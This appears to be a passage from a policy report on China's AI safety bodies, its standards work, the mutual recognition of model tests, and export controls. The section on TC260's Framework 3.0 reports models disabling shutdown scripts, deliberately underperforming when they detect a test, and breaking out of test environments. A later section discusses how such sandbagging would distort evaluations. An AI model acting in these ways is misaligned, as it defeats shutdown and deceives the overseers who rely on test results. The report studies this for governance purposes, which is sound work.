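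The arrangement is less convenient for foreigners. Suppose the British institute wanted to run the same test of hacking skills in London and in China and compare the scores. CnAISDA could host the first meeting but has no testers. The laboratory could run the test, but there is little sign that it can make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over an unreleased model. CAICT runs its own evaluations, for which Chinese companies can register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Only a regulator could act on alarming results, and no regulator is a member of the network. The British institute would need to talk to several bodies, and an understanding with the network would probably not bind any of them.

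A partner also has to check each member separately. The United States put BAAI, one of the network's members, on its Entity List in March 2025, so an American group that is free to talk to the network must still be careful about what it shares with BAAI. Singapore avoided the problem of finding the right counterpart by working on red-teaming directly with BAAI. A foreign institute can also approach the laboratory directly, and for a technical project this may well be quicker than going through the network.

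### The Development and Safety plenary of 2025

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the same day as the laboratory's plenary on science. Concordia AI reports that no main forum or plenary at the conference had focused explicitly on safety before.

Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the national planning agency, told the audience that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". The network had said this from the start, but until then no official had publicly confirmed it. The tie Huo described is looser than in Britain, where the institute is part of the government. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the planning agency might be the network's patron. Huo's appearance is consistent with that suggestion but does not confirm it.

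Huo praised the AI-45° Law in the same speech. This probably helped the laboratory more than praise at its own plenary would have, because he was speaking at an event of the whole network.

The head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT tests models and helps write standards, so Yu's concerns could eventually affect what Chinese developers have to do.

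### What the companies promised

The plenary also produced a revised set of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium under the industry ministry's guidance, had released the first version in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. It closely followed the commitments that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The revised version has seven parts:

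1. Set up safety teams.
2. Test models for safety.
3. Protect data.
4. Secure the infrastructure that models run on.
5. Be transparent about models.
6. Prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations.
7. Take part in international dialogue on AI safety and share good practice.

The first five are unchanged. The sixth is now broader but vaguer, because it no longer mentions AI agents or embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and does not define frontier risks. The seventh is new and gives companies a stated reason to meet foreign specialists, which is CnAISDA's own purpose.

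Accounts differ on who signed. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader objected in a comment below their article that the July text was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original promises. Concordia AI counted five new signatories on the commitments' website in addition to the first 17, and the new ones included the phone makers Honor and Vivo. Neither the comment nor the count suggests that DeepSeek withdrew.

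Whether the companies keep these promises matters more. The website summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the descriptions fairly generic and uninformative about individual companies. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds, but none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments by October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

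### A closed-door evening in July 2026

The network's best-documented event of 2026 was much smaller. On 18 July, during WAIC, it held an evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banking networks. The co-hosts were three Tsinghua centres and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people took part, including members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

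Yao opened with three categories of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means people think less for themselves as they rely on AI. He argued that trust has to come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. Xue spoke on assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei on safety benchmarks. The participants then discussed evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and what AI safety institutes are for.

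The laboratory contributed a talk by one of its researchers, Xu Jia, on a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models come from software engineering and usually grade an organisation's procedures on a scale from improvised to systematic. The organisers' account does not describe this model's levels. If it follows the usual pattern, it would complement the laboratory's risk framework, whose published results grade AI models but not how well companies manage their risks.

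This programme does not fully match Triolo's account of the Chinese safety community. In his account, Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while institutions in Beijing work out which risks matter and what the standards should be. He counts maturity models as Tsinghua's work, but at the dialogue the laboratory presented the maturity model, and Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing. The members' roles evidently overlap more than he describes, which may be another reason why the government did not want to choose between them.

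The organisers reported no agreement or joint project, and their summary contains almost nothing about critical infrastructure, despite the title. That year's WAIC issued a more specific official statement, warning that frontier models pose potential threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asking leading AI companies to develop their models prudently.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC in July 2025 but gave few details. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, representatives of 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*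 (2026).

According to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, operates outside the UN system. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

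Membership grew quickly. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By November the foreign ministry cited 38 founding members. Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026) reports that China's legislature had by then ratified the agreement, and that a ministry spokesman said China was taking the lead in doing so. The spokesman also said China would now work to get the organisation running, so the organisation had probably done little by then.

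The laboratory has no documented role in WAICO. The foreign ministry's account of the agreement does not mention the laboratory, and neither does Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, which sets out the organisation's aims. This is unsurprising, since governments sign treaties and the laboratory is not part of a government. WAICO could still use it as a technical adviser or a training centre, and since both are in Shanghai, this would be easy to arrange.

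### Has WAICO replaced the network?

In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation, then still a proposal, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. On this view, China's internet regulator would keep control of domestic rules while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad.

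That had not happened by late 2026. CnAISDA held its dialogue two days after the WAICO signing, and the report of that evening still described it as "representing China" in contacts with safety institutes around the world. The two bodies also deal with different countries. None of the six delegations the network named at its dialogue came from a country listed as a WAICO founder in the main reports. CnAISDA exists to meet safety institutes and similar bodies, which Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea all have.

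The prediction may have been premature, because WAICO has barely started. It would be more plausible if WAICO began to set standards for testing models, or if a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, became an observer, which Graylin suggests watching for. But CnAISDA may face stronger competition from official diplomacy. China and the United States launched a government dialogue on AI in May 2026, and Concordia AI was still analysing the dialogue's next steps in October, after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump. If the two governments discuss frontier risks directly, American officials will have less need for CnAISDA, which has no staff, as an intermediary.

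### Development first

Frontier risks are at best a small part of WAICO's stated priorities. The chair's statement from the 2026 conference says WAICO aims to bridge the "AI divide" by helping developing countries build and use AI. It also discusses dangerous models, human control and terrorist misuse, but in separate points that it does not assign to WAICO. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body with mostly post-Soviet members, lists safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives, after wider cooperation and better access to the technology. In November the foreign ministry's spokesman stressed practical cooperation and capacity building.

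Some foreign analysts see a commercial and political motive in this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO was a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. She said China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations had not been very successful, though she found this offer more attractive than most. Graylin thinks China means WAICO to set standards and create dependencies before the UN's talks on AI produce anything binding, but he finds its programme similar in substance to a fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing power. When the UN collected more than 1,500 submissions for its dialogue on AI in Geneva that July, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building. Many governments are therefore asking for a development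 agenda, whatever China's motives.

WAICO would be a poor place to negotiate over frontier risks even if its members wanted to. Duncan Cass-Beggs, a Canadian governance specialist, argued at CnAISDA's launch in Paris that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends mainly on the major countries that have the technology. WAICO does not include the United States, which has that technology, and some of its members, including Laos and Cameroon, have no frontier developers.

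The greater danger is that WAICO will take up Chinese diplomats' time and the money available for AI cooperation, leaving CnAISDA as it is. There is no public evidence of this so far, and the two agendas overlap in one area. In a document presented in Paris, CnAISDA asked leading AI countries to help others build platforms for safety testing. A course for model testers from WAICO's member states would serve both agendas, and the laboratory already has a public toolkit of benchmarks it could teach from. Neither the laboratory nor WAICO appears to have announced such a course.

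## Chairing China's working group on AI safety standards

In March 2026, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, set up a working group on AI safety, known as WG9, and made Zhou Bowen the chair. Regulators can make TC260's standards compulsory, whereas neither CnAISDA nor WAICO can tell a Chinese developer how to build or test a model.

TC260 announced the group on 20 March, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and invited organisations to join the same day. A special group for emerging technologies, which also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing, had previously handled most of its AI safety work. Zhou has four vice-chairs:

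- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cyber emergency response team;
- Wei Kai of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank;
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security;
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body that tests the security of IT products.

Wei already takes part in international dialogue, having signed the Shanghai Consensus. The other three work for bodies concerned with network defence, policing and security testing. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to the conference agenda published by SESEC (2026). SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies and receives European Commission funding.

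WG9 had 89 member organisations by its first meeting. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm among them. Members vote on drafts, so these companies presumably have a formal say that a visiting foreign scientist lacks.

### From proposal to binding rule

A TC260 standard starts as a project proposal, which the relevant working group discusses. One organisation leads the drafting, and the group's members vote on whether the text is ready for public comment. The drafters then revise it and submit it for approval and publication. By April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security, and had over 80 more in progress.

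Only mandatory national standards bind companies directly. Recommended standards, technical guidance documents and practice guides are voluntary, although regulations can refer to them and customers can write them into contracts. Regulators can also use them to judge whether a company has been careful enough. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has held back from new binding AI laws and uses TC260's documents to keep its influence.

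WG9 is working on two mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human personality, such as companion chatbots. The CAC published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. The standard will supply the technical requirements. The main points of debate include users' over-reliance, the deletion of a chatbot's memories and the protection of children. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved in April 2027.

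The other covers AI agents. The CAC proposed it, and the telecoms company China Mobile leads the drafting. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, records of what an agent does, and a way to shut it down in an emergency. These are practical defences against loss of control, though the draft covers agents on ordinary phones and computers as well as in the cloud. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, critics object that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

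### Three meetings and a new framework

At WG9's first meeting, in Zhuhai on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for stronger international cooperation, including ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The agenda was more domestic, with eight new project proposals, five standards already in progress and two translations into foreign languages. TC260 published its priorities for the year four days later:

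- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing the maturity of organisations' safety capabilities;
- human-like services;
- agents;
- guardrails;
- data and personal information.

The list does not include biological misuse, and it covers loss of control mainly through the work on agents. The chair's interest in frontier risks had not yet shaped much of the programme.

The group grew quickly. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 people from more than 200 organisations attended the second meeting, in Shanghai in May, to discuss 16 proposed national standards. The laboratory hosted the third meeting on 18 July, during WAIC. According to a report on the Sina news site, members discussed the agent standard and voted on whether to release for comment six guidance documents on AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency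 management and government services.

The maturity model that Xu Jia showed to foreign delegates at CnAISDA's dialogue that evening matches one of TC260's priorities for the year, but it is unclear whether the two projects are connected.

TC260 has published a new version of its best-known AI document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, every September since 2024. The non-binding framework lists risks and remedies, some of which TC260 later turns into standards. Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC expected this scale to lead to new national and sector standards, and TC260 was already inviting experts to help draft one on grading AI applications. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 warned about criminals adapting open-source models but offered few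 remedies beyond stronger assessment of security flaws.

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the drafting bodies, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. The laboratory could be one of these, but the announcement mentions neither it nor WG9. Zhou's chairmanship alone does not show that he helped write the framework.

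TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much closer to the concerns of the scientists' dialogues than WG9's list of priorities is. It raises the question of whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems, and concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

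Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in state broadcaster 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the framework a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that companies' self-assessments should be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre admitted that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. The laboratory has the skills to do some of this testing, which would give it a more regular role in regulation.

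### What it would take to recognise a foreign test

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts the results of safety tests carried out in another, so a developer whose model had passed in Shanghai would not have to repeat the test in London. The action plan issued at WAIC in July 2025 had called for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing before Zhou raised the idea. Concordia AI pointed out, however, that the plan identified no government body to carry this out.

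Two competent institutes can test the same model for the same risk and get very different scores. Suppose the laboratory and an institute in London both want to know whether a model could help an amateur with a dangerous biological procedure. Both give the model the same 100 procedures, each with one planted mistake, and count how many mistakes it finds. They have agreed that a model scoring above 50% needs extra safeguards.

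The laboratory allows one attempt per procedure, and the model scores 20%. The London institute allows five and counts a procedure as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, all five fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the model should score about 67% in London. The same model then needs extra safeguards in London but none in Shanghai, though neither institute has made a mistake. Which method is better depends on the threat. Five attempts are a fair test if the amateur could recognise the right answer among five, but otherwise they exaggerate the danger.

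The number of attempts is only one of the things the institutes would have to settle.

| What must match | How a mismatch changes the score | What each side would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A translation may be harder than the original, and a model may have seen a published task in training | The tasks or a shared sample, and their origin |
| Effort to draw out abilities | More attempts, better prompts, tools or extra training can all raise the score | Prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget |
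| Scoring | One side may give credit for noticing a mistake, the other only for correcting it | Marking rules and a set of marked answers |
| Access to the model | A model that refuses to answer can look incapable, and versions differ | The exact version and which safeguards were on |

Even with a perfect match, there would be some disagreement, because chance alone can easily move a score of 20% on 100 tasks by eight points in either direction. The institutes should therefore decide in advance how large a gap they will investigate.

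The institutes can most easily get equal access to models with downloadable weights, because both can run the same file. For a closed model they need the developer's help, and an American company may not want to give a Chinese state-backed laboratory a version without safeguards. Disclosing the tasks is also risky. Good biological tasks may contain dangerous knowledge, and any task that leaks into training data stops being a useful test. The institutes could share half of their tasks and keep the rest private, then check whether the model does equally well on both halves.

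Agreement between two institutes' results could also be misleading if a model behaves as the new framework describes and performs badly on purpose when it detects a test. Both institutes might then get the same low score, so they would need to compare how hard each had tried to bring out the model's real ability.

Some of China's existing tests would not be ready for such an exchange. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but it has historically published results without naming the models. A foreign institute cannot check a score without knowing which model it belongs to. Institutes would also have to recognize tests one at a time, because Chinese tests of 安全 can cover political content as well as dangerous capabilities. London could accept a biology score from Shanghai but not a score for politically correct answers, and could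 still set its own threshold for releasing a model.

### Joint tests and the international network

It is unclear whether any foreign institute has tested a model jointly with the laboratory, and the laboratory's two main technical reports on frontier risks do not record such a test. Singapore's red-teaming work with BAAI is a precedent for cooperation between a foreign government and a Chinese institute. The laboratory uses Inspect, British testing software, which would make it easier to match effort and scoring in a joint test with Britain, but the two sides would still have to agree on tasks and access.

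China's relationship with the international network of AI safety institutes is similarly unsettled. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes, but that does not make it a member. The network first met without China, and it is unclear whether it has since offered the country any formal role.

Chinese standards bodies are also working through other channels. In the framework's principle on international cooperation, TC260 names WAICO, which does not include the United States, as a platform for aligning rules and technical standards. China has more influence in traditional standards work, where it leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). A common standard for running a test would help with recognition, but the subjects in that headline, data governance and human-computer interaction, are not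 closely related to frontier risks.

### A more useful contact, and a less private one

The chairmanship makes Zhou more useful to foreign scientists. In 2024 *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended the laboratory as a partner on technical work and TC260 as a partner on standards, and foreigners can now reach both through him. If a British researcher persuades him that five attempts are a better test than one, Zhou can propose the idea to a group that writes rules for Chinese companies.

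Zhou cannot make the group adopt it. The CAC and China Mobile have more direct control over the agent standard, and the members vote on drafts. In March 2026, TC260 set up a separate study group to track international standards and help prepare China's proposals. Lin Ning of the China Electronics Standardization Institute chairs it, so Zhou is not the committee's main representative on international work.

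Zhou now works regularly with security officials, in a committee chaired by a senior internet regulator, and this is a drawback for foreigners. If a foreign researcher shows him a new way to get past a model's safeguards, CNCERT or the Ministry of Public Security's institute may hear of it. This is a risk of the arrangement, not a claim that any leak has occurred. CNCERT has good defensive reasons to want such information, and in March 2026 it warned the Chinese public about attacks on OpenClaw agents. But the same information could also be used to attack AI systems.

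The security bodies also make the contact worthwhile, because a testing method they have accepted in WG9 is more likely to survive when regulators apply it. A method that only the laboratory's scientists support could remain a research paper. How much a foreign institute should share therefore depends on the subject. It can discuss marking rules, the number of attempts and margins of error with little danger, since much of this is already public. Working attack code and detailed biological tasks are more dangerous to share, and a joint test that needed them would require its own agreement on who may see them.

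## Export controls and political limits on foreign cooperation

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is probably the Chinese institution most like the laboratory. It has government backing, trains and tests large models, holds a yearly conference and belongs to the same safety network. On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to send it US technology. Any American who works with the laboratory has to consider whether it could also be listed.

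The department published very little of its case. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the academy acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization", and developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The bureau named no contract, military customer or chip. It accused the academy jointly with Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company on the same floor of the same building, so it is unclear which of them allegedly worked on chips.

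The academy objected at once, saying it was "shocked" that the department had listed "a private non-profit scientific research institution" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that it also said its research was open to the public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither point really answers the charge, because an institute can publish most of its work and still do some for the military. But the department has not published evidence that would let outsiders check the charge.

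The academy will find it hard to get off the list, because removing a name takes a unanimous vote of a committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The committee can add a name by majority vote, without warning or public comment.

### What a listing forbids and what it leaves legal

A listing restricts what Americans may send to an organisation. They need a licence to send the academy anything covered by US export rules, including software and technical knowledge, and the department reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also covers some goods made outside the United States with American technology, so it can apply to British or Singaporean partners too.

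The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) confirms that American companies may still deal with listed organisations and that the rules do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers to them. The restrictions apply to exports, so an American may still read the academy's papers or buy something from it. The IEEE, an American professional body for engineers, lets employees of listed organisations attend its open meetings, publish in its journals and review other people's papers.

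Partners often withdraw further than the law requires. The bureau encourages caution by treating transactions "of any nature" with a listed organisation as a red flag, and violations can bring criminal penalties. Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities* tells staff at the US national laboratory that they may need to examine a visitor's CV, passport, funding and military affiliations before a scientist from a listed institution can give a guest lecture. Even if the export lawyers find no obstacle, managers must still approve an exception to the "general practice of declining these activities".

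Host institutions have reason to be cautious, because a lecture that goes badly could lead to an investigation or the loss of federal money, while the benefit of a better-informed Chinese safety researcher goes mostly to other people. Berkeley Lab asks managers to consider the risk of not engaging, but only as the last of seven questions. Elmgren and colleagues expected the academy's listing to have a chilling effect partly because the legal boundaries are unclear on a subject as technical as AI.

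### The laboratory's own status

The laboratory does not appear to be on the Entity List. It was not one of the 12 organisations in the 2025 rule that listed the academy. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that the Commerce Department added no names between October 2025 and 26 June 2026.

The laboratory's absence from the US Entity List since October 2025 is better evidence of a trade truce than of American confidence in the laboratory. The Commerce Department paused export-control actions affecting China after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan that month. In June 2026 it also held back a plan to list more than 100 Chinese companies, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. Before the truce, the department had been willing to list institutes of this kind. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025),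 from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added Peng Cheng Lab in January 2025, less than three months before the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was listed.

The Pentagon keeps two lists of its own. The 1260H list names "Chinese military companies", and WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 new parent organisations and 48 subsidiaries in the June 2026 update. No public report seems to place the laboratory among them. The 1286 list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon links to "problematic activity", such as unauthorised technology transfer. The laboratory is not on the July 2026 version, which is reproduced in USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List*.

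However, the 1286 list does include several institutions connected to the laboratory. Fudan University, Xidian University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University were added on 23 July 2026, six days after Jiang Yugang of Fudan and Gao Xinbo of Xidian had discussed AI safety at the laboratory's forum. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds the AI talks with the Brookings Institution, is also on the list. Taking part in Track II dialogue evidently does not protect a Chinese institution from American suspicion.

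No US agency appears to have publicly accused the laboratory of military work. The broadest accusation against Chinese science comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse* describes a "pervasive and deeply troubling pattern" of Pentagon-funded research with Chinese institutions tied to the defence industry. The report does not seem to single out the laboratory. But general suspicion of state-backed Chinese institutes can affect the laboratory even without a finding against it, and leaves it with no specific accusation to answer.

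### What SenseTime's listing implied

SenseTime, which the laboratory's first director founded, has been on the US Entity List since October 2019, when the Department of Commerce added it and 27 other Chinese organisations over surveillance in Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives foreign policy as the ground. The listing was not a finding about the laboratory, which opened nine months later.

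SenseTime's listing did not extend to the laboratory by association. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that a listing does not in itself apply to a legally separate affiliate, unless the affiliate acts as a front for the listed company. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any organisation at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the new rule for a year after the Busan meeting. If the rule is back in force, it would cover the laboratory only if SenseTime and other listed organisations together owned at least half of it, and nothing suggests that they do.

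ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a law firm's guide, explains that even a large minority stake or an overlapping board is a red flag that calls for extra checks. Tang Xiao'ou's double role would probably have raised that flag, but he died almost two years before the rule existed. The practical risk today is in joint projects. An American who sends controlled software to the laboratory knowing that SenseTime's engineers will also use it is in effect exporting to SenseTime.

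### Three things an American scientist might do

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university wants to work with the laboratory by speaking on a panel at WAIC, writing a paper with one of its researchers, and sharing a set of safety tests. The table compares the rules for doing these things with the laboratory and with the listed Beijing academy.

| Activity | With the laboratory | With the Beijing academy |
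|---|---|---|
| Speaking on an open panel | No export licence | No export licence, but her university may say no |
| Co-writing a paper for open publication | Usually no licence, though her funding may be at risk | Usually no licence if she transfers nothing controlled |
| Sending unpublished test software | Depends on the software and its intended use | Licence needed, and refusal likely |
| Sending a closed model's weights | Depends on the model and its intended use | Licence needed, and refusal likely |

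Panels are the easiest case because US export rules generally do not restrict what people present at an open conference. The IEEE defines a meeting as open if anyone interested and technically qualified may attend, any fee is reasonable, and attendees may take notes. A public WAIC session should qualify. The private sessions of the scientists' dialogue in July 2025 would not, because they were invitation-only. Those sessions were still legal, and discussing red lines rarely requires controlled technology, but a participant who described unpublished, controlled technology there could not have relied on this exemption.

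Whether a researcher can write a paper with the laboratory depends largely on who funds her. Export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and are free to share, but the Pentagon's funding rules are stricter. Since the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research involving any institution on the 1286 list, according to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm. It has also warned researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may harm their chances of federal funding.

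The laboratory is not on that list, but a Pentagon-funded researcher could lose her grant if her co-author there also holds a post at Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit all their cooperation with listed institutions, according to a later issue of the Shenzhen bulletin. This makes large consensus papers riskier because every contributor's affiliations are hard to check, and a cautious university may prefer its scientists not to sign.

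Sharing tests is the hardest form of cooperation to judge. If a researcher in the United States publishes her tests for anyone to download, they are generally outside the export rules, and the laboratory can use them as it already uses Britain's Inspect software. But some tests are useful only while they remain secret. She can send many ordinary programs to an unlisted Chinese institute without a licence, though she would still have to check the particular software and whether the laboratory might put it to military use. Showing source code to a foreign visitor in the United States can also count as an export to that person's country, and may need a licence if the visitor works for a listed organisation.

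Access to a closed American model depends first on its developer, which could give the laboratory an online account or, much less likely, a copy of the weights. An account transfers far less technology, but the government can still intervene. The Shenzhen bulletin of June 2026 reports that the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) identifies the developer as Anthropic and reports that the models became available again on 1 July. The ban would have interrupted any joint test that was using either model.

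### China's controls

China proposed its own export controls on AI on 16 October 2026. The draft from the commerce and science ministries covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes two levels of control. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for uses such as national defence. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) say companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules.

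The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not online access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign tester could therefore still question a Chinese model over the internet and measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, but would need the weights to find out what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards and trained it further.

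The ministries do not seem to want to end open releases of model weights. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Foreign testers would then get the weights only after release, too late for their results to prevent the release.

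The draft probably affects the laboratory's own models less than those it tests. The largest models in its 2025 report were well below the threshold, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above it. The ministries did not name any models, and "world-leading capabilities" could also apply to a smaller one, such as a Shusheng model unusually good at chemistry. The laboratory and an American institute might need permission from both governments to exchange restricted models before release.

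The commerce ministry gave "ensuring that AI remains under human control" as one aim of the draft revision. The laboratory's scientists use similar words in their dialogues with foreigners, but the ministry uses them to justify keeping technology at home. It described the revision as routine and not directed at any country. It published the draft while the two governments were making progress in their own talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents, so export controls and dialogue can evidently advance together.

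Older Chinese rules require a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country. In March 2024 the internet regulator waived this and related procedures for data from academic cooperation, as long as it contains no personal information or important data. The exemption should cover most test scores. It is less certain to cover a collection of working attacks on Chinese models, which officials could well consider important data.

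When scientists have to submit data from government-funded research to a foreign journal, national rules from 2018 also require them to give it to their own institution first. Data that involves state secrets needs approval before anyone shares it abroad. The State Secrets Law also requires people whose jobs involve secrets to get permission before they leave the country. It is not public whether any of the laboratory's staff have such jobs, or what rules the laboratory sets for receiving foreigners. A visitor may therefore not know whether a staff member who declines to answer a question is being cautious, obeying a rule or unsure of the answer.

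### What Zhou praises and what he warns about

Zhou Bowen's interview with Fan and Jiang in July 2026 shows how he handles the political side of his job. He credited China's growing role in AI governance to its leaders' consistency, its lead across the whole field, from talent and computing power to models and applications, and its proposals' combination of theory and practice, which he said gets Chinese scholars more attention in international academic discussion.

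Zhou did not criticize Chinese policy, but he gave his tiger-cub warning about AI in the same conversation. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs within five years. He argued that AI needs governance because even leading experts misjudge how technology and society affect each other.

He praises the state, but his warnings are about the technology and sometimes the industry, as in 2024, when he argued that investment in safety had fallen behind. He did not address how this could have happened if the country's leaders had balanced development and security as consistently as he said.

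Xi had encouraged open-source AI in his speech at the same conference. Zhou was more neutral, though hardly dissenting, when he told the reporters that open and closed models each have their value and that companies should choose according to their business.

The laboratory does not appear to have publicly criticised any Chinese law, ministry or leader. Zhou came closest in 2025, when he suggested that the government should monitor AI systems for vulnerabilities, which implies that it was not yet doing enough. The laboratory's risk tests do not cover surveillance or military use by a state, but most Western developers' safety policies also concentrate on other dangers.

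### What silence can show

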